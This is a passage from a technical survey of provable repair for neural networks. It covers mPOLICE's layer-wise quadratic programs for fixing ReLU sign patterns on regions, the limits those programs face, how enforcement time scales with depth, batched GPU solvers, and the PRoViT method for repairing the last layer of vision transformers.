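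Ataei and colleagues use the same two intervals to show why adjusting only the bias is not enough. With w fixed at 1 and the same margin, the signs (+, −) are impossible because b would have to be both at least 0.1 and at most −3.1. The signs (−, +) are possible with b = −1.1, but the squared change is then 1.21, twice that of the QP solution.

The smallest change in the parameters may not produce the smallest change in the neuron's output. On [2, 3], the original neuron outputs 2 to 3. After the QP's change for (−, +), it outputs 0.35 to 0.8, while the bias-only solution outputs 0.9 to 1.9 and keeps the original slope. Later layers or further training can compensate for the smaller outputs. APRNN addresses this more directly because its objective also includes the change in the outputs.

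Besides protecting against rounding errors, the margin rules out dead neurons. With δ = 0, the conditions for (+, −) allow w = 0 and b = 0, and this is the QP's solution, with an objective value of 1. Zero counts as either sign, so the dead neuron satisfies both conditions, but it outputs zero everywhere and does not separate the regions. If no other neuron separated them, the network would be affine across the gap. A very small margin causes a milder form of the same problem. For these signs the solution is w = −2δ and b = 3δ, so at δ = 0.001 the neuron still switches at x = 1.5 but never outputs more than 0.003 on the first interval.

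The QP also solves the case where POLICE alternated between two triangles without success. With δ = 0.1, it changes the neuron z = y − 0.8 to approximately z = 0.21x + 0.83y − 0.93, which is negative at the corners of the first triangle and positive at those of the second. The squared change is only about 0.09, because tilting the boundary slightly is enough to separate the triangles.

### When no weights fit the signs

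The QP for a neuron has a solution exactly when a hyperplane can separate the regions assigned plus from those assigned minus without touching any of them. Any solution gives such a hyperplane, w·x + b = 0, by the vertex lemma. Conversely, suppose a hyperplane a·x + c = 0 separates the two groups, and let r be the smallest value of |a·x + c| over all the vertices. Multiplying a and c by δ/r gives every vertex the required margin. If all regions have the same sign, no separation is needed, and w = 0 with b = δ or −δ always works.

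The size of the margin therefore affects how large the weights must be, but not whether a solution exists. If the convex hulls of the two groups are a distance g apart, the pre-activation must change by at least 2δ over that distance, so the length of w is at least 2δ/g. In the example, g = 1 and the minimum length is 0.2, which is the size of the weight in the (+, −) solution.

A neuron cannot have the signs +, −, + on the intervals [0, 1], [2, 3] and [4, 5]. The point 2.5 is halfway between 0.5 and 4.5, so the neuron's value there is the average of its values at those two points. Both are positive, so the average cannot be negative. The signs −, +, − are impossible for the same reason, which leaves six of the eight combinations.

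More generally, a hyperplane in d dimensions can divide m regions into a plus group and a minus group in at most

2·[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d)]

ways, where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For ten regions in the plane, at most 92 of the 1,024 sign combinations are possible. For a fixed number of inputs this number grows only polynomially with m, so finding the cheapest signs for a single first-layer neuron is not hard in low dimensions. Any real difficulty must come from high dimensions or from the way the choices in one layer affect the next.

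A second layer can produce sign patterns that the first cannot. For example, two first-layer neurons can compute h₁ = ReLU(1.5 − x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 3.5). Both output 0 on the middle interval, and on each outer interval one of them outputs at least 0.5. The second-layer neuron z = h₁ + h₂ − 0.25 is then positive on the first and third intervals and negative on the second, with a margin of 0.25.

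Neither sign rule ensures that the QP has a solution. For example, suppose two squares of side 0.2 are centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and a rectangle between them spans −1 to 1 in x and −3 to 1 in y. For the neuron z = y + 0.5, the average over the corners is 0.5 for each square and −0.5 for the rectangle, so the averaging rule gives +, + and −. But the point (0, 0) is inside the rectangle and halfway between the centres of the squares, so no line can have both squares on one side and the rectangle on the other, even though the three regions do not overlap.

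This can't happen in the first layer with only two regions, because a hyperplane can always separate two polytopes that do not touch. In deeper layers, it can happen with two. If every first-layer neuron is off on both regions, the second layer receives all zeros for both, and no later neuron can have opposite signs on them. A sign choice that requires little change in one layer can therefore rule out every useful choice in later layers. As with APRNN, a failure rules out only the chosen signs, and here only for the current earlier layers.

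### Distinct patterns do not make the functions independent

If two regions have different sign patterns, the network does not have to compute the same affine function on both. The two functions are still related, most closely when the patterns differ in a single neuron.

For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where D has a 1 on its diagonal for each active neuron. Suppose neuron k is off in the first region and on in the second, and all other signs agree. Switching it on changes one diagonal entry of D from 0 to 1, so

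f₂(x) − f₁(x) = c·(w·x + b),

where w and b belong to neuron k and c is the column of W₂ that contains its output weights. The slope matrices of the two functions differ by cwᵀ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of w, so its rank is at most one. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove this relation for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. It also holds in deeper networks if all the other signs agree, because the earlier layers then compute the same affine function for both regions, and the later layers pass the difference on through the same matrices.

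One consequence is that the two formulas must agree wherever w·x + b = 0. This rules out the earlier example in which the output should be 0 on [0, 1] and 1 on [2, 3]. The difference between the formulas would have to be 1 everywhere, but a neuron that changes sign between the intervals is zero somewhere in the gap. A network whose patterns differ in one neuron cannot satisfy both rules, however long it trains. Two neurons are enough:

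f(x) = 1.25·ReLU(x − 1.1) − 1.25·ReLU(x − 1.9).

Both are off in the first interval and on in the second, where the slopes cancel, so the output is a constant 1.

With several outputs, the rank of the difference between two regions' slope matrices can be an obstacle. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) show in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that this rank is at most the number of neurons whose signs differ between the regions, again for one hidden layer without biases. Suppose a network with inputs x and y should output (0, 0) in one region and (x, y) in another. The slope matrices differ by the identity matrix, which has rank two, so at least two neurons must change sign between the regions. The same limit holds at any depth, because the signs can be changed one at a time and each change adds a matrix of rank at most one.

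Alexandr and Montúfar give an example with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The first three hidden neurons are active in one region and the last three in the other, so two signs differ, and the difference between the two regions' slope matrices has rank at most two. The matrices have 32 entries in total, but varying the network's weights can change them in only 26 independent directions.

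Further relations appear with more than two regions. Finkel and colleagues show that, in a network with one hidden layer, switching a given neuron on changes the slope matrix by the same amount wherever this happens. Suppose four regions differ only in the signs of two neurons, with both off in region 1, one on in each of regions 2 and 3, and both on in region 4. Then

f₄ = f₂ + f₃ − f₁.

If the output is 0 in the first three regions, it must also be 0 in the fourth, so a rule requiring 1 there cannot be satisfied. The rules conflict even though all four patterns are distinct.

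Flipping a single sign may therefore not be enough. Regions that are far apart often differ in many neurons anyway, because many boundaries pass between them, and the relations then leave more freedom. If training cannot satisfy the rules, however, the number of differing signs is worth checking before lengthening the training or raising the penalty.

### What the enforcement step proves and what training achieves

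Immediately after an enforcement step, each neuron has the same sign at all vertices of a region, so the network is provably affine on each region. This guarantee requires that the QPs have solutions and that the solver is accurate enough. Ataei and colleagues use SCS, which solves the QPs only to within a tolerance, but the signs are still correct if δ is larger than the resulting error.

The proof applies only to the parameters at that moment. POLICE recomputes its bias shifts at every training step, so its network stays affine in the chosen region throughout training. With mPOLICE, the next gradient step can push a boundary back into a region, so Ataei and colleagues repeat the enforcement at intervals and once more at the end.

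To impose the output rule, they add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = data loss + λ × constraint loss.

The constraint loss sums the violations of the required equations and inequalities at the vertices. The weight λ is zero during a warm-up period so the network can first learn the general shape of the target. After that, λ increases if the violations persist, and training stops early if they fall below a tolerance ε.

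The two parts of the procedure can interfere, because training on the penalty can change the signs and correcting the signs changes the output. A low constraint loss before the last enforcement step therefore does not prove that the finished network obeys the rule. The user has to evaluate the network at the vertices again after that step to find the worst remaining violation.

If the rule is an inequality, g·f(x) ≤ d, the user can allow for the tolerance ε by training with the limit d − ε instead. A network that exceeds this stricter limit by at most ε at the vertices satisfies the original rule exactly. This does not work for equations, because they allow no deviation in either direction.

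### Imposing the rule exactly in the last layer

Once the signs are in place, the last layer can impose the rule without a tolerance. Let h(v) be the output of the last hidden layer at a vertex v. The hidden layers no longer change, so h(v) is a list of known numbers, and the network's output there is W·h(v) + b, with only W and b unknown. The rule becomes

g·(W·h(v) + b) ≤ d for every vertex v,

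which is linear in the unknowns. An LP or QP can find the smallest change that satisfies it. No ReLU follows the last layer, so the change cannot disturb any signs, and by the vertex lemma the rule then holds throughout each region. APRNN's final LP works in a similar way.

The objective can also include accuracy. With the hidden layers fixed, the mean squared error on the training data is a convex quadratic function of W and b, so one QP can find the last layer that best fits the data among those that satisfy the rule.

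In the example with outputs 0 and 1, the two hidden neurons ReLU(x − 1.1) and ReLU(x − 1.9) give the following conditions, where a₁ and a₂ are the output weights and b is the output bias:

- At x = 0 and x = 1, both neurons are off, so b = 0.
- At x = 2, 0.9a₁ + 0.1a₂ + b = 1.
- At x = 3, 1.9a₁ + 1.1a₂ + b = 1.

The only solution is a₁ = 1.25 and a₂ = −1.25. With the first neuron alone, the conditions would be 0.9a₁ = 1 and 1.9a₁ = 1, and the solver would report that no solution exists. Penalty training on the same network would end at a compromise between the two conditions, and the user might not know whether more training would help.

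If the program for the last layer is infeasible, the network may still be able to obey the rule with different signs or different hidden weights. But the test is quick, and a successful run enforces the rule exactly, up to rounding, rather than approximately.

### The spiral and sine experiments

Ataei and colleagues first tested mPOLICE on a classifier that separates two interlocking spirals in the plane. The network had one hidden layer of 32 neurons, and the constrained regions were two squares on the spiral arms. They trained the network without constraints for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), then ran an enforcement step with majority voting after every later epoch.

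Several of the network's boundaries cut through both squares before the first enforcement, and none did afterwards. The loss jumped at epoch 30 and then fell steadily as the rest of the network adapted. Each enforcement step still raised the loss, because the network could no longer bend inside the squares, where the spiral curves. The run ended with an enforcement step, so the finished network had this extra loss too.

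In a two-dimensional regression task, they trained for 3,000 epochs and enforced the signs only every 50 epochs. Less frequent enforcement takes less computation, but boundaries may lie inside the regions for most of training and then have to be removed at the end. The two tests use different tasks and losses, so comparing them does not show which schedule gives better accuracy.

These tests required the network to be affine without prescribing its values. The third one added output rules. A network with one input learned sin(x) under two constraints:

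- On the interval from π/3 to 3π/4, the output must equal sin(π/3), or about 0.866.
- On the interval from 4π/3 to 7π/4, the output must be at most −0.5.

Training began with 1,000 epochs on 1,024 points with λ = 0. A fine-tuning phase of up to 200 epochs then raised λ gradually.

| | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 0.0260 | 0.0008 |
| Mean squared error outside the constrained regions | 0.0044 | 0.0072 |

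The violation fell by a factor of 34, while the error elsewhere rose by 64%. Some of this increase is unavoidable. At 3π/4 the sine is 0.707, but the rule holds the output at 0.866. Because the network is continuous, its output can only return to the curve gradually, which causes errors over that distance.

Nearly all of the difficulty came from the first rule, which contradicts the target. On the second interval the sine never rises above −0.707, so a network that fits it well already meets the second rule's upper limit of −0.5.

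The violation after enforcement is probably larger than the reported 0.0008. A network that followed the sine exactly would miss the required value by 0.159 at 3π/4 and have no violation at the other three endpoints. The square of 0.159 is 0.0253, very close to the 0.0260 reported before enforcement, so both figures are most likely sums of squares. In that case, 0.0008 corresponds to an output error of up to 0.028, or about 3% of the required value, which may be acceptable for a curve-fitting task.

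The last-layer QP could remove this error with just four conditions, one for each endpoint. If the last hidden layer's outputs at the four endpoints are affinely independent, the output weights and bias can be chosen to give any desired values there, so both rules would hold exactly. Affine independence means that none of the four outputs is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1, and it requires at least three neurons in that layer.

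Because of the relation between the two affine functions, a close fit on both intervals in this task requires sign patterns that differ in at least two neurons. If they differed in only one, the function on the second interval would have to meet the constant 0.866 somewhere in the gap and fall to −0.5 or less by 4π/3. Its slope would have to be −0.745 or steeper, so it would reach −1.48 or less at 7π/4. That obeys the rule but fits poorly, since the sine there is −0.707.

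### Covering a non-convex region with convex pieces

Many regions of practical interest, such as the free space around an obstacle, are not convex. With mPOLICE, the user can divide such a region into convex pieces and give each its own sign pattern.

Ataei and colleagues illustrated this with a network that learned a saddle-shaped function and had to be affine on two squares. When the squares were far apart, several of the network's linear regions lay between them, and the function could bend freely there. When the squares were within ten times machine precision (the smallest relative difference that the computer's number format can represent near 1) of each other, the gap effectively became the boundary between two linear regions, and the squares effectively formed one larger shape.

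The guarantee still does not cover the gap. Ataei and colleagues suggest that this hardly matters in reinforcement learning with discrete time steps, because the gap is so thin that the system can jump over it. That argument is reasonable for most runs, but it does not prove that no state ever falls in the gap.

A tiny gap also makes the network sensitive to rounding error. At least one neuron must change sign between the squares, and its pre-activation has to change by 2δ over the gap. In single precision, a gap of ten times machine precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ wide, so with δ = 0.001 the pre-activation would need a slope of about 1,700 somewhere in the gap. A neuron in the first layer would need weights that large. Reducing δ lowers the weights but also lowers the margin by the same factor, so near coordinates of size 1, the rounding error in the pre-activation can be a noticeable fraction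 of the margin whatever δ is.

If the pieces touch, like the simplices in Tao and colleagues' ACAS Xu repair, there is no gap between them. The separating neuron is then zero on the shared side, so the margin must be zero at that side's vertices. The user can keep a nonzero margin at the other vertices, which prevents the QP from choosing a dead neuron.

For example, an L-shape made of the rectangles [0, 2] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 2] can be divided into two convex quadrilaterals by a cut from the outer corner (0, 0) to the inner corner (1, 1). The neuron z = y − x is zero at both ends of the cut. It is −2 and −1 at the lower piece's other corners, (2, 0) and (2, 1), and 1 and 2 at the upper piece's other corners, (1, 2) and (0, 2). If every other neuron also keeps a constant sign on each piece, the network is affine on each. Using the convex hull instead would also constrain the triangle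 with corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), where the network can now bend.

Rounding errors do little harm along such a cut, because the ReLU's output stays close to zero even if a pre-activation that should be zero comes out slightly positive or negative. The cut does restrict the network, because the function is continuous and the affine functions of the two pieces must therefore agree at every point along it. Regions whose rules require different outputs along a shared boundary must be separated by a gap, and the network has to change more steeply across a narrower gap.

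## How enforcement time grows with depth, width and vertices

Dividing a non-convex region into convex pieces adds vertices, and each vertex adds an inequality to every neuron's QP. Ataei and colleagues timed single enforcement steps of mPOLICE with different numbers of vertices and networks of different width and depth. They found that enforcement time grew roughly linearly with the number of vertices, and concluded that depth has an "exponential impact" on it. Based on the solver's operation count, enforcement time should grow linearly with both the number of vertices and depth, which supports the first finding but not the second.

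### The mPOLICE timings

The test used two separate circular regions in the plane and a spiral pattern as the training task. Ataei and colleagues varied the number of vertices from 8 to 64, the width from 8 to 64 and the depth from 2 to 8. The time for one enforcement step increased with all three:

- At depth 2, it rose steadily with the number of vertices, and faster in wider networks.
- At width 32, it also rose steadily with the number of vertices, and faster in deeper networks.
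- With 8 vertices, it rose rapidly with depth, especially in wide networks.

Enforcement time does not depend on the number of training examples, because the QPs contain only the vertices. Enforcement therefore takes a smaller share of the training time on a larger data set.

The SCS solver ran on the CPU while the network trained on a GPU, so each enforcement step had to copy every layer's vertices to the CPU and the results back. Ataei and colleagues did not prioritize speeding this up.

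In the spiral classification and two-dimensional regression tasks, enforcement made training 5 to 25% longer. The spiral classifier is especially easy because it has two inputs and a single hidden layer of 32 neurons. The two constrained squares have eight corners in all, so each enforcement step solves 32 QPs with three unknowns and eight inequalities each. The overhead also depends on how often the signs are enforced. In the regression task they were enforced every 50 epochs, and enforcing them after every epoch would have taken about 50 times as much solver time.

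For the sine task, 1,000 epochs of ordinary training took 46.87 seconds and fine-tuning took 14.14 seconds, or 23% of the 61.0-second total. The fine-tuning time includes both the QPs and further training of the network. At the earlier rate of 0.047 seconds per epoch, 200 epochs of training would take 9.4 seconds, leaving 4.8 seconds for the penalty and the enforcement steps, or more if training stopped early.

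Enforcement adds nothing to the running time of the finished network.

### Operations in one layer

A hidden layer of m neurons that follows another layer of the same width needs m QPs, each with m + 1 unknowns and P inequalities, where P is the total number of vertices across all regions. If each of the two circles has 64 vertices, P is 128, and a layer of 64 neurons has 64 × 128 = 8,192 inequalities.

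Interior-point solvers are a common choice for small QPs. They approach the solution in a series of iterations, each of which solves a system of linear equations. Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *CuPIQP*, describe a version for dense problems, meaning those in which most coefficients are non-zero. In each iteration, the solver combines the inequalities into a square matrix with one row per unknown, then factorises that matrix. For n unknowns, the first part takes about Pn² operations and the second about n³/3. With n = m + 1, one iteration for all m neurons takes about

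m·[P(m + 1)² + (m + 1)³/3]

operations. The table shows the result for the widths in the experiment, with 8 and with 64 vertices per circle.

| Width | 16 vertices in all | 128 vertices in all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| 16 | 100,000 | 620,000 |
| 32 | 940,000 | 4.8 million |
| 64 | 10 million | 40 million |

The operation count grows linearly with the number of vertices but is not proportional to it, because factorising the matrix takes the same number of operations for any number of vertices. At width 64, using eight times as many vertices takes four times as many operations. The count's growth with width is between cubic and quartic. When there are many more vertices than neurons, the first term dominates and doubling the width multiplies the count by about eight. In a very wide layer, the second term dominates and the factor approaches 16.

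SCS uses a different method. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming*, Baicev, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that solvers of this type can factorise a matrix once and reuse it for many iterations that each take little compute. Running time may then grow more slowly with width, but it depends heavily on the number of iterations.

Solving m small QPs takes far less work than solving a single large one. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for transformers, uses a single QP for a whole layer, with one unknown per weight. A layer of 64 neurons with 64 inputs each would have 4,096 unknowns. Factorising one dense 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 4,000 times as many operations as factorising 64 dense 64 × 64 matrices.

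For regions with few dimensions, most of the growth with width is avoidable. Once the earlier layers have constant signs on a region, they compute an affine function there, so the vertices of a polygon still lie in a plane in deeper layers. With the bias included, the constraints from one polygon involve at most three independent directions in a neuron's parameter space, and those from two polygons involve at most six. The smallest change that satisfies the inequalities is a combination of these directions, because any other component would make the change larger without affecting the pre-activations at the vertices.

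The QP therefore needs six unknowns instead of 65. The directions are the same for every neuron in the layer, so the program has to find them only once. At width 64 with 128 vertices, an interior-point iteration for the whole layer would then take about 300,000 operations instead of 40 million. In general, N regions in D dimensions give at most N(D + 1) directions, so the method saves nothing when this number exceeds the layer's width.

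### Whether the growth with depth is exponential

Each additional hidden layer of the same width adds another m QPs of the same size. If the solver needs about the same number of iterations in every layer, the total time grows linearly with depth. The running time of POLICE, which needs no solver, also grows linearly with depth if all layers have the same width.

Enforcement time can rise steeply between depths 2 and 8 even if it grows linearly with depth. The first hidden layer receives only the two input coordinates, so its QPs have three unknowns and take almost no time to solve. Going from two hidden layers to eight therefore raises the number of slow layers from one to seven, so the time should rise about sevenfold while the depth only quadruples.

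The contrast is greater if the depth includes the output layer. In Ataei and colleagues' formal problem statement, a network of depth L has L − 1 layers with signs to enforce. If their timings use the same definition, a network of depth 2 has no layers that are slow to enforce, and one of depth 8 has six. At width 64 with 16 vertices, the operation count rises about a thousandfold from depth 2 to depth 3 and then grows linearly. Fixed overhead, such as starting the solver for each neuron, would hide part of this jump in the timings.

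Linear and exponential growth would be difficult to distinguish over a range as short as depths 2 to 8, and Ataei and colleagues do not fit a curve to their timings. If the time grew by 50% with each layer, it would increase by a factor of 11 over that range. If it grew linearly and the first layer took almost no time, it would increase by a factor of seven, and a moderate change in the number of solver iterations could account for the difference.

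The number of iterations may well increase with depth. If each layer halves the distance between the values that two regions produce, the distance after seven layers is 1/128 of the original. A neuron that has to separate the regions with the same margin may then need a weight vector 128 times as long. The inequalities also become nearly parallel, which tends to slow down solvers like SCS. The time could therefore rise much faster than linearly because the QPs become numerically harder, rather than because there are more of them. Copying data between the processors is a less likely explanation, because it adds a similar amount of time for each layer and so would make the growth steeper but still linear.

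The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU network with L hidden layers of m neurons has at most (m + 1)ᴸ affine pieces along a line. At width 64, this limit is 4,225 for two layers and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for eight. But mPOLICE doesn't list the pieces, so their number has no direct effect on its running time.

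The limit is also far above the number of regions networks produce. Qi and colleagues found about 1,150 regions in a square and 12,700 in a cube for untrained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The theoretical limit even along a single line is 35,937. After 10,000 epochs of training on random labels, the number in the square rose to 3,929 with 500 examples and fell to 68 with 10,000 examples.

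To find out whether enforcement time grows linearly or exponentially with depth, one could time each layer separately and record the solver's iterations, the time per iteration and the time spent copying data. If the eighth layer takes as long as the second, the total time is linear in depth. Exponential growth would require each layer to take longer than the previous one by a roughly constant factor.

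A wider range of depths would help too. Going from 8 to 32 hidden layers would multiply enforcement time by 4.4 if growth is linear, but by almost 17,000 if time grows 50% per layer. The test should include untrained and trained networks, since training can change the distance between the regions' values in deeper layers.

### Solving many small programs at once

A GPU can solve a layer's QPs in parallel, and their similarity makes this easier. Every neuron in the layer has the same vertices, and its chosen sign only determines whether the pre-activation must be at least δ or at most −δ. The QPs therefore share the quadratic part of the objective and the constraint matrix. They differ only in the linear part of the objective, which depends on the neuron's original weights and bias, and in the limits on the pre-activations.

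Baicev and colleagues designed OSQP-LF, a mode of the OSQP solver that can solve batches of this kind. It multiplies the shared matrix by a block of vectors, one for each QP, so the GPU reads the matrix from memory only once per multiplication. For matrices with up to about 100,000 non-zero entries, an iteration with 16 vectors took little longer than one with a single vector. The constraint matrix of a 64-neuron layer with 128 vertices has only 8,320 entries.

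The solver was tested on 19,200 portfolio problems with 3,000 stocks each, in batches of 20. The table gives the total time for a version with 50 risk factors at two levels of accuracy. A warm start begins from the solution of an earlier, similar problem.

| | Tolerance 10⁻⁴ | Tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, cold start | 1,513 s | 1,914 s |
| One at a time, warm start | 74 s | 409 s |
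| In batches, warm start | 19 s | 73 s |

At the looser tolerance, warm starts reduced the time by a factor of 20 and batching by a further factor of four. In a version with a full covariance matrix, batching reduced it by only a factor of 1.4. Warm starts may suit mPOLICE well because it repeats enforcement during training, and the weights may change little between steps. The looser tolerance would also suffice as long as the solver's error in the pre-activations stays below the margin δ.

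Narrow networks may gain little from a GPU. Song and colleagues tested their GPU solver on robot-control quadratic programs in batches of 64 to 16,384. With small batches, a solver running on eight CPU cores was faster in all five tests, but with the largest batch, the GPU solver was 1.3 to 4.3 times as fast in four of them. mPOLICE has to finish one layer before starting the next, so each batch can contain only one layer's neurons. Even the widest networks in the mPOLICE experiment would give batches of only 64, the smallest size in these tests.

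These timings exclude the time spent copying data between the CPU and the GPU. If the network is already on a GPU, solving the QPs there avoids this copying and could be worthwhile for smaller batches.

Other results also depend on the type of problem:

- *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) describes a test with up to 16 portfolio QPs at a time, in which batching gave no speed-up. One problem took 15.8 milliseconds and 16 took 260, and a simple loop was 1 to 12% faster than the batched version.
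- In *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (2026), going from 16 to 64 problems multiplied the time of a batched GPU solver by 1.5 in one test and 3.4 in another. The solvers that handled the problems one after another took at least four times as long. These were graph problems with a more complicated type of constraint than a QP has.

SCS, the solver used for the mPOLICE timings, now also has GPU versions, so a new test could compare CPU and GPU times with the same solver. A GPU could make wide layers much faster to process, but it cannot process the layers in parallel, so the time would still grow at least linearly with depth.

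### Input dimension and vertices

The input dimension D affects enforcement time mainly through the number of vertices in the region. A box has 2ᴰ vertices, or 65,536 for 16 inputs, and one APRNN repair with that many vertices took more than three hours. Replacing the box with a simplex that contains it seems an obvious way to save time, because a simplex has only D + 1 vertices.

However, the simplex is much larger. A D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and one corner at the origin fits inside a simplex with a corner there and one at distance D along each axis, since the simplex's sloping side passes through the cube's opposite corner. The simplex's volume is Dᴰ/D!, which is 2 for a square, 4.5 for an ordinary cube and 26 in five dimensions. Moving one corner closer to the origin means moving another further out to keep the cube inside, which makes the volume larger still.

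The simplex also extends much further from the origin than the cube. In the head-on encounter of ACAS Xu, the intruder's distance ranges from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and its direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. A simplex that starts at the lower ends of these ranges would extend to a distance of 3,000 feet and a direction of 0.54 radians, or 31 degrees. The network would have to be affine on this larger region. If the user also imposed the rule at the simplex's vertices, it would apply to many encounters it was not meant for.

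The user can compromise between the two shapes by dividing the inputs into groups, enclosing the range of each group in a simplex, and combining the simplices into one region. For a 16-dimensional cube, this gives the following choices.

| Inputs per group | Vertices | Volume relative to the cube | Furthest reach along an axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the cube itself) | 65,536 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 256 | 2 |
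| 4 | 625 | 12,945 | 4 |
| 8 | 81 | 173,140 | 8 |
| 16 (a single simplex) | 17 | 881,658 | 16 |

In high dimensions, a large increase in volume can come from a much smaller stretch in each direction. Groups of four increase the volume by a factor of 12,945, the same increase as stretching the cube by 81% in every direction. The extra region matters only if the network has to be nonlinear there.

Cutting the box into simplices avoids the extra volume but does not reduce the work. Tao and colleagues cut a five-dimensional box into 120 simplices for an ACAS Xu repair. Each simplex had six vertices, so there were 720 conditions per neuron, compared with 32 for the whole box, but the network can compute a different affine function on each simplex.

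For a box, layer-by-layer enforcement does not actually need the vertices. Suppose the earlier layers are already affine on the box. A neuron's pre-activation is then an affine function of the network's inputs, a·x + c. If the box has centre μ and extends rᵢ in each direction i, the smallest value of this function on the box is

a·μ + c − (r₁|a₁| + … + r_D|a_D|),

because each input can independently take its worst value. For instance, the box [0, 2] × [0, 1] has centre (1, 0.5), and its half-widths are 1 and 0.5. The function x − 3y + 4 is 3.5 at the centre, so its minimum is 3.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 1, which it reaches at the corner (0, 1).

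The slopes aᵢ are linear in the neuron's unknown weights. To include the formula in the QP, one adds an unknown tᵢ for each input, requires tᵢ ≥ aᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −aᵢ, and replaces |aᵢ| with tᵢ. A positive sign with margin δ then takes one more inequality:

a·μ + c − (r₁t₁ + … + r_Dt_D) ≥ δ.

A negative sign works the same way, with the signs of a and c reversed. Each neuron now needs 2D + 1 inequalities per box instead of 2ᴰ. In 16 dimensions, that is 33 instead of 65,536.

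This condition is equivalent to checking every corner. PREPARED uses a similar calculation but loses precision after the first layer, because its network may not be affine inside the region. In this method, the earlier layers are affine on the box, so the formula remains exact at every depth. The averaging rule for choosing signs does not require evaluating the corners either, since the average of an affine function over the corners of a box is its value at the centre.

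As published, POLICE and mPOLICE process the vertices one by one, so their running time on a box still grows exponentially with D. The formula shows that this growth comes from listing the corners, and that making the network affine on the box doesn't require it. For other polytopes described by inequalities, LP duality can similarly replace listing the vertices, as it does in REASSURE.

### Polygons in place of round regions

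A disc has no finite set of vertices, so the constrained region has to be a polygon. If the polygon's k vertices are equally spaced on the circle, it covers a fraction (k/2π)·sin(2π/k) of the disc, and the guarantee does not cover the remaining slivers along the edge. A polygon whose sides touch the circle from outside covers the whole disc and some additional area.

| Vertices | Share of the disc covered by the inner polygon | Area of the outer polygon relative to the disc |
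|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90.0% | 105.5% |
| 16 | 97.4% | 101.3% |
| 32 | 99.4% | 100.3% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 100.1% |

Doubling the number of vertices of an inner polygon cuts the uncovered area to about a quarter and, according to the operation count, at most doubles the enforcement time. But an inner polygon never covers the whole disc, however many vertices it has. If the rule has to hold everywhere in the disc, an outer polygon with eight vertices is a better choice than an inner polygon with 64, because it covers the whole disc and takes less computation. The network then has to be affine on an area 5.5% larger than the disc.

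## 2024 to 2026: repairing transformers

The largest networks in the mPOLICE timing test had eight layers of 64 neurons. Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, have millions or billions of parameters, and the functions they compute are not piecewise affine. Researchers have still repaired transformers with provable guarantees, mostly by editing a single layer near the output. All but one of these guarantees cover only a finite list of inputs, and the exception covers tiny regions.

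### Why sign patterns do not carry over

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors, one for each word, part of a word or patch of an image. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the whole list. To get the weights, it computes a score for each vector, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Both the weights and the vectors they multiply depend on the input.

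A list of two numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose the items are x and 0, and their scores are also x and 0. The weighted average is then

x·eˣ/(eˣ + 1).

Suppose the rule requires this value to be at least −0.25 for every x from −2 to 0. The value is −0.24 at x = −2 and 0 at x = 0, so the rule holds at both vertices, but it fails at x = −1, where the value is −0.27. In a ReLU network, one could split the interval at the kinks and check the new vertices. That doesn't work here because the curve has no kinks and bends throughout the interval, so no piece of it is affine.

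The same formula defines SiLU, a smooth activation that many transformers use between their attention layers. GELU, another common choice, has a similar shape. The slope of a ReLU depends only on the sign of its pre-activation, but the slope of a SiLU or GELU changes with the pre-activation's value, so holding the signs constant does not make these activations linear. APRNN could handle Hardswish by pushing every pre-activation onto a straight part of the curve, but SiLU and GELU have no straight parts. Replacing them with ReLUs would not solve the problem, because the attention layers would remain.

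Repairing the last layer at single inputs avoids this difficulty, because the output at each input is still linear in that layer's weights and biases, whatever the earlier layers compute. A linear program can therefore correct the outputs at a finite list of inputs, but this guarantees nothing about the inputs between them.

### PRoViT: thousands of images, one layer

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) applies this idea to image classifiers. For each image in the repair set, the correct label must score higher than every other label. The networks distinguish the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network, ViT-B/16, has about 86 million parameters and passes 768 numbers to its last layer. An LP for that whole layer has 769,000 unknowns, and each image adds 999 comparisons. Solving it with 700 images took 28,115 seconds, and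 with more images the computation ran out of memory.

PRoViT changes only the scores of labels that occur in the repair set. All other scores stay fixed, so the LP requires the correct label's score to exceed the highest of these fixed scores and the new scores of the other editable labels. The 700 images had 14 different labels, which leaves 10,766 unknowns and about 14 conditions per image. This LP took 261 seconds. It cannot lower the score of a wrong label outside the set, so it could miss a repair that the full LP would find. It succeeded in all the reported tests.

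The main test used photographs with added fog, frost, snow or brightness. The table gives the repair time and, in percentage points, the drawdown and the gain in accuracy on other photographs with the same labels. ViT-L/32 has about 300 million parameters.

| Network and repair set | LP only | Brief fine-tuning of the last layer, then LP | Fine-tuning of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32, 2,000 images | 0.01 / 43.8 / 440 s | 0.08 / 49.1 / 541 s | 76.8 / 24.7 / 8,502 s |
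| ViT-L/32, 10,000 images | 0.02 / 31.7 / 3,095 s | 0.74 / 37.8 / 3,576 s | over 20,000 s |
| DeiT, 2,000 images | −0.01 / 44.8 / 386 s | −0.01 / 50.0 / 535 s | 81.5 / 36.2 / 2,681 s |
| DeiT, 10,000 images | 0.05 / 31.5 / 2,576 s | 0.62 / 37.5 / 3,291 s | over 20,000 s |

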